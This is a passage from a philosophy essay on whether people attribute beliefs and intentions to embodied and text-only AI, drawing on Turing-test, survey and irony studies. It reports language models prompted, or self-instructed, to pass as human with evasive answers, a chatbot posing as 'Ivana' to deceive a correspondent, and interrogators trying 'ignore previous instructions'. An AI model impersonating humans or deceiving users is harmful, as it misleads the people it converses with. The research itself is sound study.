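Comparing many kinds of machine makes it harder to see the body as the decisive factor. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each person saw a picture and a two-sentence description of half of them, and rated each one from 0 to 100 on questions about agency and experience. The agency questions were about the ability to make plans and work towards goals, and the ability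 to exercise self-control. The experience questions were about pain and pleasure.

People did not generally rate machines with bodies higher on agency, the question closest to having intentions. Of the AI systems, they rated Cicero highest, with an average of 39. Cicero is a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and has no body. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go and has no body either, was also near the top, along with a humanoid robot called Sophia and a self-driving car. Jennie, a robot puppy, was lowest at 22. People gave ChatGPT less agency than Sophia but more than Jennie.

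The puppy scored highest on pain and pleasure, though its average was only 17, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. A lifelike body and a social role may encourage people to think that a machine can feel without encouraging them to think that it can plan. That would be a problem for anyone who treats "mind" as a single quantity that physical presence raises or lowers.

The descriptions probably influenced these ratings a great deal. People read that Cicero can negotiate and use deceptive strategies against the best human players, and that Jennie responds to touch and sound. A careful reader could rate Cicero above Jennie on planning from that alone. People hadn't met most of these systems, so they were largely judging machines they had only read about, and an hour with the puppy might have changed their answers. None of the questions was about belief. Still, if people thought that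 only something with a body could have goals, they probably wouldn't have put two programs that play board games at or near the top.

Ladak and colleagues also asked how responsible each system would be for causing a bad outcome, and how wrong it would be for it to harm someone. The self-driving car scored highest on these questions, at about the level of a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored relatively low. This isn't surprising, since a car can run someone over, while a program that lies at Diplomacy usually does little harm outside the game. Perhaps a machine's physical presence affects whether people hold it responsible more than whether they think it plans.

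### When a language model has a body

Developers can now connect language models to robots, so researchers can test whether a body helps people tell what sort of mind, if any, they are dealing with. Hriscu and colleagues had 34 people in Barcelona talk to IVO, a robot with two arms, wheels and a synthetic voice. For half of them, a language model chose what the robot said and when it moved. For the other half, a hidden person made those choices and typed the robot's words. Each participant asked the robot for information about a university building and could give it a package to deliver. They did each task twice, once with the robot staying in place and once with it approaching them and following their head movements.

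After each of the 136 interactions, the participant guessed whether a human or an AI had been in control. They were right 71 times (52%), about what chance would give. They mistook the human operator for an AI 50 times but the AI for a human only 15 times, so they must have answered "AI" in about three-quarters of cases. Whether the robot moved around made no difference to their accuracy.

These participants were asked to identify the operator, and weren't asked what the robot believed or wanted. The experiment also had no group without the robot, so it can't show what the body added. It does suggest that a body in the room doesn't help people much in detecting a mind. When a human with ordinary beliefs and intentions was answering their questions, participants usually thought it was a machine. The robot's body may have encouraged that guess, because most people who meet a talking robot expect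 a computer inside it.

Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, want to separate the effect of a robot's appearance from the effect of how it talks. They built a simulated robot that looks like a small wheeled platform and uses a language model to describe its actions. It can describe the same trip across a bookshop in terms of its beliefs and intentions, the purpose of its movement, or coordinates and motor commands. Researchers could show everyone the same trip, vary the description, and test which description leads people to attribute more mind to the robot.

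So far this is only a platform. The "results" in the paper are sample conversations, and no participants took part, so there is no evidence yet about what people attribute to the robot. The platform also needs some corrections before it is used in an experiment. In one of the mechanical descriptions, the robot reports the coordinates of a bookshelf as its speed. If people trusted that version less, it might be because it was wrong, not because it left out beliefs. The idea is still good, because the effects of a robot's speech and its body are easy to confuse in ordinary experiments. If people attributed as much mind to a wheeled robot that talks about its beliefs as to a humanoid that doesn't, much of the effect researchers have credited to bodies might come from language.

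### A toast to a robot with no arms

All of these findings depend on what people mean when they answer. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) ask why people chat to robots, show them things and thank them, even though they know that robots are machines. When a robot stops moving, people may wonder whether it has fallen asleep or its battery has died.

One of their examples is a recorded conversation between three Danish adults and Smooth, a robot that brings people water. Smooth offers a drink in English, and one of the adults, referred to as Beth, takes a glass. Smooth has no arms and can't raise a glass itself, but when it says "Cheers!" Beth lifts hers slightly and says the same. Then she laughs and speaks to the others in Danish while still looking at the robot, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

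On Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's theory that people treat robots as depictions, Beth must keep track of three things: the metal and plastic machine, the features of it that represent something, such as its voice and the way it turns to face her, and the character they represent, who is offering her a drink. Beth talks to the character, ignores the missing arms because they aren't part of the representation, and shifts her attention back to the machine when she wants to comment on it.

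If they are right, a person who says "it wants me to take a glass" is talking about the character, like a viewer who says that Donald Duck wants his popcorn back. The students who rated Ellis's lie may also have treated the robot in the photographs as a character in a story about a kitchen, without considering whether the machine could lie.

Clark and Fischer's account doesn't depend on a body. They list Siri and Alexa as interactive depictions, alongside social robots and ventriloquists' dummies. A body adds to the depiction, because people can see the character turn, approach and hold something out. That could explain why physical presence makes robots more engaging, even if it doesn't make anyone believe the machine has a mind.

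Several commentators replied to Clark and Fischer that people treat robots as real social agents, especially when they interact with them. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer respond that a real social agent is a living being that can interact socially with humans, so a robot can only be an artificial one. They add that anyone who says people "see" a robot as a real agent is admitting that it isn't one. This doesn't answer the commentators, whose claim was about what people take robots to be. People can take something to be what it isn't without pretending, as when they mistake a wax attendant for a member of staff.

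Clark and Fischer have a better answer to the point that people have real feelings about robots. Such feelings, even when strong and lasting, don't show that an owner thinks the robot has a mind. Owners of Aibo, a robot dog, have described it as a pal or as part of the family, but audiences also cry at films, and their sadness is real even though they know the story is made up. Audiences can stay absorbed in a story for a long time without reminding themselves that it is fiction, until something goes wrong, such as a stage light burning out.

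The trouble with this view is that almost anything a person does with a robot could count as pretence. To test it, researchers need cases where someone who is pretending would act differently from someone who isn't. Clark and Fischer mention one such case, in which a theatre audience is shocked when Hamlet stabs Polonius but nobody calls an ambulance. If a robot said it was frightened of being switched off, its owner's willingness to give up something valuable to prevent this would be better evidence that she wasn't pretending than her tears would be.

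### Pretending, predicting and believing

Veit and Browning think Beth is switching between Dennett's intentional and design stances as it suits her. People also differ in personality and experience, which would explain why one of Beth's companions walked round the back to see what the robot was carrying and the other kept his distance. Veit and Browning intend their suggestion to add to the depiction account rather than replace it.

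The two ideas seem to suit different cases. The intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour, and a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car needs to predict what the car will do. Beth's toast involved no prediction. She was joining in a small social ritual, which is easier to understand as play. Physical presence could matter in both cases, since it makes the play more absorbing and the predictions more urgent.

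Datteri thinks researchers have been too quick to say that people attribute mental states to robots without believing the robots have them. He holds that attributing a belief to a robot is the same as believing that the robot has it. People can therefore attribute a belief without saying anything, and saying "it thinks the ball is on the left" as part of a game doesn't count as attributing one. If he is right, Thellman and Ziemke's question about attribution can't be separated from their question about whether people think robots have minds.

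This is partly a dispute about the word "attribute", which most of this research uses more broadly. But Datteri is right that a tick in a questionnaire doesn't show what the person meant. Besides the realist, the sceptic, the agnostic and the person who is playing along, he describes a reductionist, who thinks something non-mental inside the robot makes the sentence true. She might take "it thinks the ball is on the left" as a correct report about the robot's memory. He also distinguishes all of these from someone who decides to talk about beliefs because it is useful, without any view of what underlies them.

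All of them could put the slider in the same place for iCub and throw the books in the bin. Their differences would come out only if researchers asked a further question, such as whether the robot really thinks so or whether that is just a handy way to describe it. The pilot survey of Swedish speakers asked a question of this kind, but only about robots in general. It would be more useful to ask people who have just spent half an hour with a robot, and others who have spent the same time with it on a screen. If more of the first group said the robot really had beliefs, physical presence would be changing what people think is true of the machine as well as how they behave towards it.

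## Do people attribute minds to those they meet only through text?

A tenant emails her landlord about a broken boiler and he replies, "I'll look into it." She has never met him, but she concludes that he doesn't intend to do anything before the weekend. People often make judgements like this about correspondents they can't see or hear, and these are the main counterexamples to the situatedness argument.

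The tenant knows that her landlord is a human being with a body. To find out how much that knowledge matters, we also need to know what people do when a machine might have written the message, and when they know that one did.

Readers often have to attribute beliefs to a writer to understand a message. Suppose someone texts a friend to ask whether Maya is coming to dinner, and the friend replies, "She has an exam in the morning." The reader will understand that Maya isn't coming, although the message doesn't say so. Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* summarises the standard explanation, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. The reader supposes that the writer believes Maya isn't coming, and the writer expects the reader to work this out. If Grice is right, people attribute beliefs in most exchanges of messages, usually without noticing.

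### Reading people without hearing them

Early researchers expected communication by computer to be cold and impersonal because text has no faces or voices. Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, argued in 1992 that people adapt by forming impressions from word choice, content and timing. He thought they mainly need more time, because each message gives them less information. In an experiment published the next year, small groups of strangers worked on several tasks, some groups in person and others by computer. Members of the online groups formed impressions of each other more slowly, but eventually came close to the groups that met in person. Walther later argued that online relationships can become more intense than in-person ones, since writers can edit themselves and readers fill in the gaps with flattering guesses.

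Readers can be confident about a writer's intentions and still get them wrong. In 2005 the psychologist Justin Kruger and his colleagues asked students to send a partner short statements about subjects such as campus food, some sarcastic and some serious. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time, whether they used email or a voice recording. Partners who heard the statements were right about 73% of the time. Those who read them were right 56% of the time, close to chance, but thought they had got about 90% right.

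These were isolated sentences, and a friend who knew the sender's views on the canteen would probably do better with a real email. But even the students who did badly still attributed intentions to their partners. They were often wrong about whether their partner was being sarcastic, even though they thought they knew.

In a study published in 2015, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley had business students make a short pitch to a prospective employer. The candidates seemed more intelligent to people who heard their pitches than to people who read the same words, and adding video to the sound made no clear difference. The next year, Schroeder and Epley reported that people were more likely to think a computer had written a text if they read it than if they heard someone speak it. Watching a silent, subtitled video of the speaker didn't make people more likely to think a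 person had written it than reading it did.

So hearing a person made a big difference to these judgements, but seeing the person's body made little. A defender of the situatedness argument could answer that voices come from bodies, and that changes of pace and pitch are bodily expressions of thought. That is fair, but a telephone conveys these cues just as well, so people don't need to be in the same room. Text removes the cues, and the evidence suggests that this makes people seem less intelligent and their intentions harder to read, but not that readers stop treating writers as people with minds.

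### Five minutes with two strangers

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that picked out patterns in what people typed and turned them into replies like a psychotherapist's. Some users credited it with understanding, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. The impression rarely lasted, and Connolly recalls that conversations with older chatbots soon became repetitive and often nonsensical.

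In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested ELIZA and three other systems in the game Alan Turing proposed. An interrogator exchanged messages with two hidden witnesses at once, one a person and the other a machine, on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The machine's messages arrived after a short delay, as if someone were typing. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human.

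Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates at their university in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games. They prompted the systems based on language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also prompted the systems to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

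| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. LLaMa's result among undergraduates is less clear. Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass because it wasn't significantly below 50%, but LLaMa scored 45% in only 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

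The five-minute games were short, typically with only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another version with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. They report that three systems in all reached at least 50%, and GPT-5 must be the third, since GPT-4o and ELIZA fell far short.

An interrogator may pick the machine without being convinced that it's human. She has to choose one of the two, so she may be guessing, or may have found the real person even less convincing. People don't always seem human in text. *Who are you?* (2026) cites earlier work by Jones and Bergen in which human participants passed as human only 66% of the time.

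### Asking about the weather

If bodies and surroundings are essential to having a mind, a sensible interrogator might ask about them. In 13% of the games, interrogators tested whether the witness knew about its situation, for example by asking about the weather. They far more often made small talk (61%) or asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences (50%).

Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models can easily imitate answers about the wind on one's face or being in love, because people have written so much about them. An interrogator who doesn't know where the witness is also can't check an answer about the weather, so the question tests only whether the witness sounds like someone with surroundings, which language models are good at.

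Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and Jones and Bergen point out that the people who used them may have been better interrogators anyway.

A world that the interrogator and witness really shared might be more useful. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the undergraduates did slightly better because they could ask one another about campus life. The evidence for this is thin, because the undergraduates did better with all but one of the strategies, whatever the subject, and the researchers had told the machines which psychology courses were on offer.

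When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many said they just had a feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators considered how the witness handled questions, or noticed that the witness didn't know something any AI should know.

### Colloquial Finnish

These experiments were in English, which supplies much of the text that language models learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, especially because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. In May 2026 they ran a three-way test of ChatGPT 5.2 with 36 participants, each of whom judged one pair of respondents and also answered questions for another judge. The judges could ask anything and had no time limit.

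In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen conclude that the model passed. With so few judges, though, Finns' true success rate could plausibly be from about a third to two-thirds, so the result doesn't show that the model is as hard to spot in Finnish as in English.

In 23 assessments, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, and they were right only twice. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent answered, in very casual Finnish, that they shouldn't worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge thought a human had written the casual answer because it had a missing comma and a slangy verb form, but it came from the machine.

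Segersven and Henttonen also looked for "situated identification", in which judges relied on signs that a respondent could sense the physical world and had a body in it. Judges used this strategy in only 14 of 178 assessments and were right about as often as they were wrong. Those who used it at least once were also less confident in their final verdicts. Fourteen cases are too few to show that the strategy is useless, and the researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of all the assessments. Still, the strategy's rarity suggests that people don't usually look for a body when they try to recognise a human in text.

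A lack of bodily experience may still reveal machines in some settings. Segersven and Ilkka Arminen had earlier run a similar test among rock climbers. The model got the facts and the slang right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Climbers probably share enough experience to notice when an account of it is wrong, whereas almost anyone can write a plausible sentence about the wind.

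In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote its own instructions for seeming human after the researchers described the study to it, although Jones and Bergen's results had suggested that machines need humans to tell them how. The instructions were to play a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes gives evasive answers. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) likewise found that some models still passed for human in group discussions between 17 people and 19 language models.

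When someone mistakes a machine for a human in a written exchange, she presumably also assumes it has beliefs and intentions like anyone else's. So written messages alone can be enough to make people attribute them. But she does so because she thinks she is writing to a person with a body, and she might withdraw all of these attributions if she learned it was a machine.

### When everyone knows it's a chatbot

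People behave socially towards computers even when nobody has misled them. In one experiment by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more highly when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper. They were apparently being polite to it, but politeness can be a habit, so the result doesn't show whether they thought the computer wanted a good rating.

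A more direct method is to ask people what they think a chatbot can do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 American adults without a background in computing in November 2024. Participants rated how capable language models were of 40 things, including reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Chen and her colleagues then grouped the abilities by how similarly people rated them. The "cognitive" group, which included knowing, remembering and reasoning, averaged 4.60, the "emotional" group 1.75 and the "physiological" group 1.12.

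The emotional group included having intentions and holding beliefs, along with having thoughts, having free will and being self-aware, although none of these is an emotion. When the researchers surveyed 604 new people in August 2025, they asked about these five abilities and five from the cognitive group. The five emotional abilities averaged 2.19, and the five cognitive abilities averaged 5.22.

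This combination is odd, because we ordinarily assume that someone who knows a shop is shut also believes it. We can't tell from the survey why people answered this way. They may say that a chatbot "knows" things only in the sense that a phone has memory. Or they may have taken "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as religious or political ones, which is a much stronger claim than believing that a shop is shut.

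"Intention" may cause a similar problem. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier report on the 2024 survey, Chen, Kim and colleagues grouped mental abilities according to a previous study of how people think about minds. The group that included "working toward a goal" and "making choices" averaged 4.68, while the group that included "having intentions" and getting hungry averaged 1.66. These group averages don't show how people rated any single ability. But people may well accept that a chatbot pursues a goal, which is all that Dennett's chess player example requires, and still hesitate to say that it has intentions.

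### What a five-minute video can change

Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had first watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines that predict words, as useful tools, or as companions. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend. The rest saw no video.

Only the companion video changed what people thought language models were capable of. It raised the cognitive average from 4.47 in the other groups to 5.00, and the emotional average from 1.62 to 2.15. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five abilities the video mentioned, and it appeared again the following year. Some participants may have gone along with what they had just heard. The emotional average still stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the video didn't persuade most people that a language model has beliefs and intentions.

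It also didn't make them rely more on a language model. In the second study, participants answered factual questions after reading a model's answers, and agreed with those answers between 74% and 77% of the time whichever video they had seen, if any. Those who had seen the machine video were more sceptical when the model contradicted itself.

People who had watched the companion video and then worked with the model's answers rated its cognitive abilities lower than those who had only watched the video (5.41 against 5.83). So using a chatbot doesn't always lead people to attribute more mind to it. But the researchers had made half the answers wrong and half self-contradictory, which would lower most people's opinion of the model.

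### Feelings and consciousness

Claims that an AI is conscious get more news coverage than claims that it has beliefs. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that its language model LaMDA was conscious, and according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* he sought legal representation for LaMDA's interests. Many people now use apps such as Replika for companionship or romance. Connolly notes that some Replika subscribers described something like grief when the company changed how their chatbots behaved. As with Aibo's owners, this shows that they were attached to the chatbots, but not what they thought the chatbots believed or felt.

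In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 American adults, two-thirds of whom gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. That figure includes everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. Respondents who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. Using chatbots may make people more open to the idea, or people who are already open to it may use chatbots more.

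*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates attributions of "experience", such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of "intelligence", such as reasoning and planning. This distinction is similar to the one between experience and agency in the comparison of 26 entities.

Beliefs and intentions are harder to classify. Planning seems to require both, which suggests they belong with intelligence, but Chen and colleagues' participants rated them more like feelings. So a survey showing that people think chatbots are intelligent or conscious doesn't establish that people attribute beliefs to them.

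### A joke about fried chicken

General questions about "beliefs" and "intentions" may not show how people read a particular message. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used irony to study this. Someone writes that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" A reader who thinks the reply is ironic must assume that its author knew she hadn't eaten healthily and meant something else.

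They showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written exchanges, 40 with an ironic reply and 40 with a sincere one, mixed in with others. They told 30 participants that the replies came from a human, and the other 29 that they came from an AI companion. Both groups read the same texts. Afterwards, participants said whether each reply fitted the statement before it. If it didn't, they said whether this was irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

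Participants interpreted about 70% of the ironic replies as irony when they thought a human had written them, and about 55% when they thought an AI had. They attributed about 15% of the supposed human's replies to misunderstanding, compared with 39% of the supposed AI's. Xiaohui Rao and colleagues conclude that people only partially take the intentional stance toward AI companions.

That is right if it means that people were less willing to attribute the intention to be ironic. But a reader who thinks the AI misunderstood is still using the intentional stance, because she explains the reply by attributing to the AI a false belief that the woman had eaten well. Some participants may have meant only that the program had malfunctioned, but "misunderstanding" was the word the researchers gave them. On its face, the result shows that people attributed fewer jokes and more mistakes to the AI.

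The researchers also measured electrical activity in the participants' brains as they read. From about half a second after the crucial word, irony usually produces a stronger response than a sincere remark does. Many researchers take this to mean that the reader is rejecting the literal meaning and looking for what the writer intended. The difference in response between ironic and sincere replies was 0.62 microvolts when participants thought a human was replying and 0.35 when they thought it was an AI. An earlier response, at around a fifth of a second, showed a similar gap.

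This is weaker evidence than the answers about irony. The analysis treats thousands of readings from the same people as though they were largely independent, which makes the gap between the two groups look more certain than it is. Rao and colleagues also interpret the response inconsistently. They take a smaller response to the AI to mean that people attributed less intention to it. But within the AI group, the response was smaller in people who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy, and they take this to mean that those people understood the irony with less effort. If a smaller response can mean either, we can't use it to measure how much intention anyone attributed to the AI.

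The participants were also reading other people's conversations with an AI they had never used. Someone who has joked with the same companion app every evening for a year might be much quicker to think it was teasing her about the chicken.

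## Does the online case refute the requirement?

The tenant who decided from one email that her landlord wouldn't fix the boiler before the weekend may well have been right, although she had never seen him. But the fact that people make such attributions doesn't by itself count against the situatedness argument. The attributions also have to be justified. Put in steps, the argument from online correspondence runs:

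1. People are often justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to correspondents they have never met.
2. In these cases, they perceive neither the correspondent's body nor the correspondent's surroundings.
3. If perceiving a body or sharing a scene were an evidential condition, nobody could be justified without it.
4. Thus: neither is an evidential condition.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Historians work out what Darwin believed from his letters, and juries decide from emails whether someone intended to defraud a customer. Anyone who rejects step 1 has to say that these historians and juries are all guessing. Even Fuchs, who is stricter than most, accepts that we can understand a letter if a person wrote it.

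The argument defeats a crude version of Premise 2, on which people must see each other. However, an observer can meet an evidential condition by knowing something as well as by perceiving it. The tenant didn't perceive her landlord's body, but she knew that he had one. So the argument doesn't refute a subtler version of the premise, on which people need only some reason to think they are dealing with an embodied person.

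### The person behind the text

Davidson (1990) gave the defender's reply long before chatbots could sustain a correspondence. *Turing's Test* describes a simpler version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with one hidden object and has to decide whether it thinks. The object writes good English and seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson agreed that this couldn't be an accident and that somebody's thought must lie behind the replies, but it might be the thought of a programmer who understood English and gave the object rules for linking words to other words. To find out whether the object itself means anything, the interrogator has to learn how its words connect to things.

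We can learn this about people in two ways. We can watch someone respond to things that we can also see. Or, if we know only that she is a person, we can infer that she learned her language in the usual way, among the things it describes. Pen friends rely on the second way. The typed test rules out both, because the interrogator can't see the object and doesn't know what it is. Davidson accepted relying on outward evidence but thought the test hid too much of it.

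A defender of the requirement can therefore say that the tenant relies on a shared world without seeing it, because she assumes her landlord learned the word "boiler" by encountering actual boilers. On this view, the online case leaves the constitutive condition intact, since the landlord meets it whether or not she observes this.

Davidson didn't care what a thinker was made of. If his best friend turned out to be silicon, he said, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still think his friend was a person. But he held that an artefact could think only if it physically resembled a person in important ways and had the right kind of history. A computer that has never come across a dog can't mean *dog* by "dog", even if someone has given it sensors and a program that make it produce the word at the right moments.

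The philosopher John-Michael Kuczynski calls this reasoning fallacious. He accepts that a thinker needs causal ties to some things to grasp certain propositions about them, but denies that it needs such ties to be rational at all. If he is right, a correspondent that can't think about dogs could still think about prime numbers.

Part of Davidson's case is also out of date. He said that, unless someone tells us, we have no basis for guessing how a computer came to respond as it does. We do know this about language models, at least in outline, because developers train them on text that people wrote. People still dispute whether that is the right kind of history, as the case of Samarkand showed.

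### Does the presumption do any work?

Opponents of the requirement reply that presuming a correspondent has a body can't justify our attributions if it adds nothing to our predictions. Suppose a human and a machine would always send exactly the same letters. A reader would expect the same things of both, so the human's body seems irrelevant.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about Searle's Chinese room in *Large Language Models*, as part of a broader defence of attributing mental states to language models. If a man who understood Chinese replaced the man following rules, nobody outside would notice any difference. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that people who deny a system "real" understanding make a claim about states that nobody can observe from outside.

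But an observer could miss the swap only if they saw nothing but the slips of paper. Anyone who opened the door could ask the man, in English, whether he knew any Chinese. Davidson makes the same complaint about the typed test. "From outside" can mean without reading the man's mind or without opening the door, and only the first restriction is unavoidable.

In real correspondence, assuming that the other party has a body often does improve prediction. The psychologist Robert Epstein described his own case in *From Russia, with Love* (Scientific American, 2007). For nearly four months he exchanged affectionate emails with "Ivana", whom he had met through a dating site and who said she lived in Nizhny Novgorod. After two months he began to worry, because she never phoned and was vague about meeting. In January, she mentioned a walk in the park with a friend. Epstein looked up the weather, which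 had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11°C) with heavy snow. When he asked her about it, she ignored the question.

These doubts all came from presuming that Ivana had a body, and so could make a phone call, get on a plane and feel cold. But they didn't settle the matter, since people do walk in the snow and some are shy about phone calls. Epstein, who had once run a competition in which judges tried to tell programs from people, finally realized that Ivana was a computer program when he sent her a message of random characters signed "With love" and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

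A description of bodily life is a much weaker test than a phone call. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reports one man's advice that people can make their dating messages stand out from AI-written ones by being "gloriously embodied", for example by describing a childhood Doberman that was afraid of the robot vacuum cleaner. But a language model can write that description too, even though it can't meet anyone in person.

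The presumption may matter even where it adds nothing to prediction. A shopper who takes a banknote to be genuine presumes that the central bank issued it. This presumption doesn't help her predict what the note will buy, since a perfect forgery would buy the same things. But it justifies her in calling the note genuine, because whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from. Davidson thinks that whether a system has beliefs likewise depends partly on its history. Someone who thinks belief is entirely a matter of what a system can be expected to do will reject the comparison, but they can't use the rejoinder to show that Davidson is wrong, because the rejoinder already assumes their view.

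### A pen friend called Tomas

Suppose that Ruth, who lives in York, has been writing for eight months to Tomas, who says he lives in Brno and wants to practise his English. Among other things, she would say that:

- Tomas believes that her train to Leeds was cancelled last Tuesday.
- Tomas wants to finish the detective story that the two of them are writing in alternate chapters.
- Tomas remembers the view of a gasworks from his childhood bedroom window.

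Then the owner of the pen-friend site admits that Tomas is a language model. It runs only when a letter arrives, and it has a file of notes on the earlier letters but no camera or web access.

Until then, Ruth was justified in all three attributions, as the museum visitor was about the wax attendant. Now she can no longer presume that Tomas has a body. If that presumption had been her only justification, none of the three attributions should still be justified.

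The one about the train holds up best. Ruth had mentioned the cancellation in a letter. Tomas's reply asked how she had got to work, and a later one suggested that she claim her fare back. If she had then written that the train was only ten minutes late, the advice would have changed. The site owner's admission changes none of this. A human Tomas in Brno would also have learned about the cancellation from her letter, without seeing the train. His body would have mattered years earlier, when he was learning what trains are. Davidson would object there, but his objection concerns Tomas's grasp of the word "train", not how Tomas learned about last Tuesday's cancellation.

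The case would be different if Tomas had written that its *own* train was cancelled. Tomas had no train, so nothing that happened on the Czech railways could have led it to correct the claim.

The desire to finish the story is harder to assess. Tomas sends a chapter whenever Ruth does, but it might do that just because it answers whatever she sends. She could find out more by not mentioning the story for a month. If Tomas kept bringing it up, proposed an ending and resisted starting anything new, a desire to finish the story would explain behavior that a habit of answering her wouldn't. In a similar example from *AI Wellbeing*, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Without the goal, these conversations would have had little in common.

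Even so, Ruth would have to give up some of what she meant by saying that Tomas wanted to finish the story. She had pictured him thinking about the plot in the bath and being disappointed if she lost interest. A system that runs only when a letter arrives does not think about the plot between letters. It does tend to steer the letters towards an ending, which is part of wanting to finish a story but probably not the part Ruth cared about most.

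Tomas does not remember the gasworks. Davidson observed that nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have heard about it. Similarly, Tomas never had a bedroom window, so he can't remember seeing the gasworks from one. Attributing the memory to him still predicts well, because the gasworks is in the notes and will keep appearing in letters, always on the same side of the canal. An attribution can therefore be useful for prediction and still be false, which is a problem for anyone who thinks predictive success is all that justifies one.

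Opponents of the requirement can answer that remembering is a special case. When we say that someone remembers a view, we make a claim about her past as well as her present state, which we don't do when we say that she believes something. That seems right, and it protects their account of belief. But it isn't clear that Tomas *believes* there was a gasworks. If Ruth asks directly and Tomas admits that it never had a childhood, the letters are easier to explain as continuing to play a role than as expressing a false belief.

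Tomas can't remember the view because it lacks the past that such a memory requires, whatever mechanism Tomas has. Being unable to picture the view would not by itself rule out remembering it, since people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, can still remember where they grew up. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls a mental state "deep" if its name applies only when a particular kind of mechanism produces the state, and "shallow" if the mechanism hardly matters. Mental imagery is deep. People with aphantasia do well at tasks such as rotating an object in the mind, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have an unusual kind of it.

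We can doubt some stated intentions without a theory of mind, simply because the system could not carry them out. Shevlin describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claude said that it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which it could not do.

### Where the two sides part

Ruth and a defender of the situatedness argument could agree on everything Tomas has written and will write, yet still disagree about whether it believes that Ruth's train was cancelled. This is the disagreement between pure and supplemented interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, takes that distinction from the philosopher William Child.

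If Ruth is a pure interpretationist, the letters settle the matter, provided that the belief makes good sense of them. The defender says that interpretability is not enough without the background condition of a shared world, which Tomas doesn't meet. Another eight months of letters wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already agree about what the letters will contain.

The defender needs a reason for adding that condition rather than another. Interpretationists have mostly added conditions to deal with awkward cases. Dennett, for example, rules out thermometers because talk of beliefs doesn't explain their behaviour any better. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined another such case, a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer looks up what a typical person would do in each situation, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke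 thought that it had no beliefs. If so, interpretability isn't enough for belief, but the puppet already has a body in our world, so it must lack something else, the right sort of process behind its behaviour.

To support the requirement of a shared world in particular, the defender needs a case in which the system's inner workings are good enough, the interpretation works, and only the shared world is missing, yet we would still deny that the system has beliefs. Tomas's belief about the train is about as close as we can get, if we grant that the system's inner workings are good enough. But it is far from obvious that we should deny Tomas this belief.

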